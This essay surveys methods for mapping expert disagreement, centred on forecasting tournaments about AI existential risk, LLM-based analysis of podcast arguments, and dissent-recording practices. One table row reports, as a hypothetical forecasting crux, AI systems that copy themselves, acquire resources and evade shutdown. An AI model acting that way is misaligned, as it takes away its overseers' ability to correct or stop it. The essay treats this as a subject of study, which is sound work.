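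Agreeing on definitions is part of locating a disagreement. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) examines whether political ideology goes with rigid beliefs. "Rigid" can mean many things, so the collaborators measured how far people revised their beliefs in response to evidence. They then tested three rival hypotheses in two studies with 6,181 participants in total.

Adversarial collaborations rarely convert anyone. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. None thought the results had favoured their opponent. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but the results better, and 27 would do it again. However, all 29 had finished or nearly finished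 their projects, and nobody who had given up replied.

Opponents can also agree on a test that doesn't matter much. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that if every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, researchers may settle for an experiment that tests only a peripheral part of each theory.

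### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) discuss threats to humanity for four months and try to persuade each other. Neither group changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments, so in April and May 2023 the institute gave a smaller group more time to discuss AI.

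*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

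Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read, made forecasts and argued online. They also met in pairs on video calls, where they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement.

The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to recent progress in AI, so the discussion itself probably changed forecasts even less than these figures suggest.

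Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the disagreement. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. But they differed on one important point. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noted that the skeptics' summary of the concerned position left out the concerned group's argument that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

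### Questions that would change a forecast

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger matter in dispute. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened, and the researchers calculated how likely catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

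The table lists each group's median for four of these events, with the concerned group first. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% |
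| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% | 24% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimate of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32% / 0.1% |
| Government requires testing of AI models before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.1% | 21% / 0.1% |

The two groups thought a theoretical solution to alignment equally unlikely. Such a solution would remove most of the concerned group's worry but leave the median skeptic's forecast unchanged, probably because the skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments. They would take a demonstration more seriously, and the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found the capabilities in the first row.

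The last row bears most directly on AI principles. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, nearly everyone endorsed testing models for dangerous capabilities. The forecasters disagreed sharply about whether government would require tests, yet in both groups the median forecast of catastrophe was the same whether or not it did. They may still have considered tests useful, because most participants seem to have treated each event as a clue to what the world would be like in 2030. A testing law might reduce the danger but also indicate that AI had become alarming enough to prompt one.

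The first row was the best crux for bringing the groups together, though it wouldn't bring them far. For one typical pair, a skeptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the capabilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely move, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives a 22.2% chance that evaluators will find the capabilities, so the expected gap is

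0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is one point less than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure and put the reduction at about 5%.

These effects are small partly because a person with a very low estimate can't expect to raise it much without contradicting that estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can expect at most a one-in-ten chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of a 1% risk already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A distant deadline also weakens cruxes, since events before 2030 provide limited evidence about 2100.

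Participants drew opposite conclusions from some events. The organisers asked what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten thought this would point to a higher risk of catastrophe, eight to a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some reasoned that such growth would show people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show AI had become capable enough to be dangerous.

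The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, halve the population or severely reduce human well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group's median estimate was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and whether it would be total.

### Dated forecasts from a larger panel

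The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of AI experts, which began in 2025, reach a larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the surveys aim to map the full range of views among experts and the public, and the reasons for those views. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered the second survey, including 63 computer scientists and 60 economists.

One question in that survey asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of them. Readers can now see which experts expected something like this, but they couldn't score an endorsement of "AI should advance science" in the same way.

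The panel's surveys can also examine one disputed mechanism at a time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth survey, which asked how using AI would affect AI research, because some experts believe it will lead to an explosion of capabilities. Two experts who endorse human control of AI may hold opposite views on this, and their forecasts would show the difference. In June 2026 the institute reported the first updates on a question from the panel's first survey. Further repeats of such questions could show whether groups that began far apart move closer as evidence arrives.

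Forecasts of whether events will happen by a given date therefore expose differences that principles conceal, but mainly differences about facts. They reveal little about people's values or which policies they would support. For example, one skeptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Some questions that look checkable are also vague. In the 2023 project, the median participant in each group gave about a 90% chance that companies would develop "powerful AI" by 2100. The researchers defined this as AI that outperforms humans cognitively in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and more than 60% of a panel of economists would have to agree that AI had reached that level. The participants were thus predicting the result of an agree/disagree vote among economists who could differ about what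 counts as a domain.

Summaries of a panel can lose detail too. In February 2026, Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's post on the fifth survey made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability, while the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how well AI forecasts.

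### Premises in podcast interviews

Researchers can compare experts' reasoning without asking them to take part in a study. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often covers AI. The interviews date from April 2018 to March 2026.

Two models separately summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI, and a third combined their summaries. The models then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises that supported each one, including unstated premises that the argument needed. They sorted the premises into five types. The examples in the table are invented and would all support the conclusion that labs should commission audits.

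| Type of premise | Example | Share left unstated in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Factual: what is or was the case | No outsider tested the company's last model. | 9% |
| Forecast: what will happen | Next year's models will help people make weapons. | 5% |
| Causal: what leads to what | Outside tests make companies fix dangerous models. | 32% |
| Evaluative: what is good or bad | Preventing an attack matters more than a six-week delay. | 43% |
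| Definitional: what a term covers | A review of documents is not an audit. | 40% |

Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests usually stated their facts and forecasts but often left out their definitions and values. Endorsements of principles also omit definitions and values. Podcast guests have two or three hours to explain theirs, so lack of space is probably not the only reason for the omissions.

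The researchers also paired every optimistic conclusion on a subject with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, and used the models to judge whether one person could hold both. On extinction risk, 82% of the pairs were contradictory, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on human relationships. Apparent opponents therefore often held compatible views. Someone can believe, for instance, that chatbots comfort lonely people and will also lead some people to neglect their friends.

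For the contradictory pairs, the models searched for the premises on which the two arguments conflicted, and separated *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable but disagreed on seven points. Four of these depended on one root, whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two roots were whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that leaves no second chance.

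In the debate on extinction, about 40% of root disagreements concerned causal claims, 26% forecasts, 19% facts, 11% values and only about 4% definitions. So the dispute is not mainly about what words mean, at least among these speakers. In the debate on relationships, about a third of the disagreements concerned values, but that debate was too small to show that this share was higher than the mix of premises would predict.

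Koçak and colleagues had two doctoral students check 200 chains of premises, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. That is good evidence that the language models represented the summaries accurately. But language models had also written the summaries, and the students did not compare the chains with the interviews or check the later judgments about which conclusions contradict each other. Some of those judgments are debatable. For example, one published disagreement pairs the claim that conversational AI can reduce loneliness with the claim that AI in relationships is concerning because human company is preferable, but a person could plausibly believe both.

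The percentages describe pairs of arguments, and the same conclusion can appear in about a hundred pairs. They also come from one podcast, whose host chose the guests and asked the questions. Unstated premises are inferences about what a coherent speaker must have assumed. Stated reasons may not be a speaker's real ones, since an expert who cares most about her company's profits is unlikely to say so on air.

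The comparison would be even more useful for people who appear to agree. Researchers could collect the reasons a statement's signatories have given elsewhere and count how many pairs hold incompatible views on what the statement requires. This would directly measure how much of their agreement is merely apparent, though only for signatories who have explained their views in public.

### Keeping dissent on paper

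Experts can also record their disagreements themselves. Haixin Dang proposes minority reports, and a committee could borrow the concurring opinion from the courts as well, in which a judge accepts the decision but for different reasons. If a committee recommended six weeks of testing, one member could dissent because he thinks two weeks are enough, while another could concur but explain that she accepts the delay only until faster tests exist. Without that explanation, a reader would count her as a full supporter.

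Published votes with reasons can do something similar for a larger group. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks prominent economists whether they agree with a statement, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose this panel to judge "powerful AI". The economists also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a comment. The center publishes each vote under the economist's name, so a reader can see when two economists who both chose "agree" had different conditions in mind.

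The panel sometimes asks about a policy's effect and its cost separately. In 2012, about 80% agreed that the American stimulus law of 2009 had lowered unemployment by the end of 2010, but fewer than half agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. A single question on whether the stimulus "worked" would have hidden this difference. However, named votes expose economists to social pressure that anonymous surveys reduce, and many votes come with no comment.

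Delphi studies are anonymous, but most, including the 2026 study of 24 AI risks, look for consensus. In 1970, Murray Turoff proposed the *policy Delphi*, a version that aims to bring out the strongest opposing views on a policy. Its organisers can stop when the answers become stable, even if they remain far apart, and report each camp's position and reasons.

The 2023 forecasts show why reporting the two camps separately describes the participants much better than a single median. At the end of that project, the highest skeptic estimate was 2% and the lowest concerned estimate was 2.4%, so the median of all 22 forecasts was 2.2%. Yet half the skeptics were at or below 0.12%, and half the concerned group were at or above 20%.

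### What it costs, and who draws the map

If each group's median is typical, the 22 forecasters spent about 1,200 hours on the project (11 × 80 + 11 × 31). By the same method, the 51 experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues spent about nine hours in total. AI may reduce the effort of designing tests, the subject of *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, but participants still have to reconsider their views themselves.

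Because the work is demanding, groups are small, and organisers tend to choose people who cooperate well. The opponents who would be hardest to reconcile may never be invited. Participants may also feel pressure to compromise after weeks of friendly discussion. There is little sign of this in the AI project, where five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. A committee that has to publish one joint text is probably more vulnerable to that pressure.

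The organisers also influence which disagreements are found. Open Philanthropy funded the AI project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants and much of the skeptics' reading. The institute's team chose which of the 250 ideas became forecasting questions, and nearly all of the questions concerned catastrophe by 2100. An expert who worries mainly about surveillance or discrimination would have found few of her cruxes on the list. A participant, not the organisers, suggested the survey on long-term outcomes, which showed how close the two groups were in their views of the next thousand years.

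Organisers can reduce this problem by letting each side nominate its own cruxes, publishing the rejected ones, and asking people outside both camps what is missing. The methods also differ in what they can find.

| Method | Group size | Main cost | Disagreement it finds best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial collaboration | A few people to about twenty | Weeks or months of joint work | Facts, causes and forecasts that would change minds |
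| Repeated forecasting panel | Hundreds | Regular surveys, then years of waiting | Expectations about dated events |
| Extraction of premises from text | Hundreds, without their participation | Preparing and checking the models' work | Causes and forecasts, and less reliably values and definitions |
| Minority reports and concurring opinions | One committee | Writing time, and the risk of displeasing colleagues | The clause a member rejects, or different reasons for accepting it |
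| Published votes with reasons | Dozens | A few minutes per question | Conditions and reasons behind identical votes |
| Delphi study that reports camps | Dozens to hundreds | Several rounds over weeks or months | Stable groups and their arguments |

For outside audits, it would make sense to start with published votes and reasons, which take little effort to collect, and use them to find the few points that divide supporters. An adversarial collaboration could then test whether six weeks of testing finds more problems than two weeks. If the experts disagree about how much delay to accept for the sake of safety, no test will settle it, and they will have to bargain or vote.
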